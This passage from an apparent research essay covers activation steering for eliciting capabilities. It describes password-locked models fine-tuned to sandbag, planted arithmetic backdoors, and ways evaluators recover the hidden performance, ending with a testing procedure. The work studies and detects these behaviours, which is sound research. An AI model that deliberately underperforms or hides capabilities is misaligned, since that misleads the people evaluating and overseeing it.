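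The vector can't have contained the answers, because training never used them and the test sums were different. Random vectors of the same length mostly just rephrased the model's output. But the 11% understates what the base model could do, since the example in the prompt gave only the final answer, which encouraged the model to skip the working. A better prompt can also bring out the ability that the experiment found. The search found two crude backdoors that the researchers had planted, but missed a subtler one in which the model swapped addition and multiplication for one pair of numbers.

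One commenter on the post objected that such vectors can push activations outside their normal range, so they may show how a network can be made to work instead of how it works now. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, later found good evidence for this. They gave a Qwen and a Llama model prompts with scrambled examples of a simple task, such as translating English words into Spanish, then added a vector that restored the right behaviour. The vector was 77 times as long as the change in activations that correct examples cause in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama. When they scaled it down to the size of that change, it did very little.

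The researchers chose these two settings because steering worked well in them, so the ratios may not be typical. They still show that a steering curve can reach a high ceiling at doses far beyond anything a prompt causes. *Activation Flow* (2026) cites related results, including one that steering moves activations to points that almost surely no prompt produces. None of this shows that the models lacked the ability, because the vectors came from prompts with correct examples. It does mean that evaluators who produce a behavior by steering can't conclude that some prompt would also produce it until they find one that does.

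Random controls address only part of the objection. In this study, the Qwen model also responded to several other meaningful directions of the same size, while Llama responded mainly to the right one. This is another reason to test vectors for unrelated tasks.

A better reply is a test in which the push can't contain the answer. Shih and colleagues trained models to track a hidden state through a series of moves, then changed the model's internal record of the current state without changing the text. The model applied the next move to the edited state in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for random edits. When they changed the next move, the answer changed to match, so the model had to work out the answer from the state the edit supplied.

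This reply works for tasks with many different right answers, but not for behaviours that look the same every time. A single fixed vector holds enough information to make a model refuse, flatter or sound hostile on every prompt, so held-out prompts don't show that the tendency was already there. To show that, the evaluator needs an ordinary prompt that has the same effect.

### Recovering performance that a model hides

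The strongest test of the information argument comes from models trained to sandbag, or deliberately underperform. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, fine-tuned eleven models to answer multiple-choice science questions correctly only when the prompt contained a password. Because the password restored the correct answers, the researchers knew how much ability the training had hidden in each model.

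Earlier work had found that adding a steering vector didn't unlock such models. Le and colleagues instead set the activations to a chosen position along the steering direction. If h is the activations, v a direction of length 1 and t the target, the new activations are

h − (h · v)v + tv

The middle term removes any v already present, and the last term adds the amount present when the model is given the password. Making this change at up to five layers recovered between 94% and 101% of the gap between locked and unlocked accuracy on new questions in every model, about as much as retraining the model to answer correctly. Using random directions instead of v recovered roughly none of the gap.

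The edit is the same for every question, so it can't indicate which answer is right. An edit that only favoured one letter would score about 25% on four-option questions. A direction built from school science questions also unlocked answers about hazardous biology, which the school questions could hardly have contained.

Le and colleagues also varied the dose in Qwen 2.5 1.5B, moving the target from the locked position (0) to the unlocked one (1). Accuracy stayed low, jumped at a threshold of about 0.61, and levelled off. The rise from 10% to 90% of the full effect took only 0.32 units. If the curve is logistic, its slope is about 14. A dose of 0.8 would then recover 93% of the hidden performance, but a dose of 0.4 would recover only 5%, so an evaluator who stopped at 0.4 could easily conclude that the model had no hidden capabilities.

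The sharpness of the step probably varies between models. In this model, zero on the original scale is about 0.29 of the way to the unlocked position, so setting the target there should recover almost nothing on that curve. But across four trained copies, it recovered 34% on average, with a standard deviation of 28 points.

The method needs an example of the model performing honestly, and that example has to match the way the model learned to underperform. A direction taken from a model prompted to answer wrongly recovered about 0% in the password-locked models. Without using the password at all, Le and colleagues recovered about 28%. The method also failed on a model with an added defence called circuit-breaking, which scrambles the relevant activations each time the model runs. On one such model, recovery appeared to be 89% when measured only by which answer letter was most probable. But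 much of the model's text was incoherent, and recovery fell to 35% once the researchers required coherent answers.

Narrow training may also have made these locks easier to open than a real one would be. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models, each fine-tuned on a narrow subject. The researchers measured how fine-tuning had changed the activations on the first few words of unrelated text, then added a multiple of that change to the model's activations as it wrote. The output resembled the training data. Mixing ordinary text into that data mostly removed the effect. A model that learned to underperform during varied training might therefore have no such clear direction. Nobody has yet tested the grafting method on sandbagging that arose by itself.

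### A testing procedure

An evaluator who wants to use response curves to look for hidden abilities could work through these steps:

1. Run both models with no added input, and report the number of trials and the upper limit on the rate as well as the rate itself.
2. Amplify the difference between the models in both directions, to find behaviours that nobody thought to test for.
3. Sweep both models with a steering vector and with at least one input that a user could supply, such as examples or cues that resemble the training data.
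4. Repeat the steering sweep with random vectors and with vectors for unrelated tasks, and score coherence separately.
5. Choose the best dose on one set of tasks and test it on another, where possible with questions that a fixed push couldn't answer.
6. If the base model still falls short, try better vectors, grafting or a short round of training before calling the ability new.
7. Look for an ordinary prompt that produces the same behaviour without steering or amplification.

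The fifth step matters because the best dose on one set of tasks may do too much damage on another. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) chose steering doses that kept the loss on other abilities within a limit, then froze them and tested them on new data. The gains in behaviour carried over well, with a rank correlation of 0.945. But only 37.5% of the doses chosen under a 1% limit passed when tested on the new data, compared with 72.7% under a 3% limit.

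The objection applies more strongly to the short round of training in the sixth step, because training examples can teach the model the ability being tested. The training is better evidence that the ability already existed if the examples come from a different subject or contain no correct answers.

The results then justify different claims:

| Result | Wording it justifies |
|---|---|
| Lower threshold, equivalent slope, floor and ceiling, and an ordinary prompt has the same effect on the base model | The base model could already do this. Fine-tuning reduced the input it needs. |
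| The same curves, but only steering works on the base model | Steering can produce this in the base model. No tested prompt did. |
| Higher ceiling after fine-tuning | The fine-tuned model did more than any tested input could get from the base model. The ability may be new, or the tests may have been too weak. |
| Steeper slope, same threshold | The behaviour is rarer under weak input and more common under strong input. A low rate in ordinary tests is not reassuring. |
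| No cases in n trials | The rate on these prompts is probably below 3/n. |
| Cases only under amplification | The behaviour is worth investigating. Its normal rate is unknown. |
| Intervals too wide to decide | The behaviour changed, but the data don't show how. |
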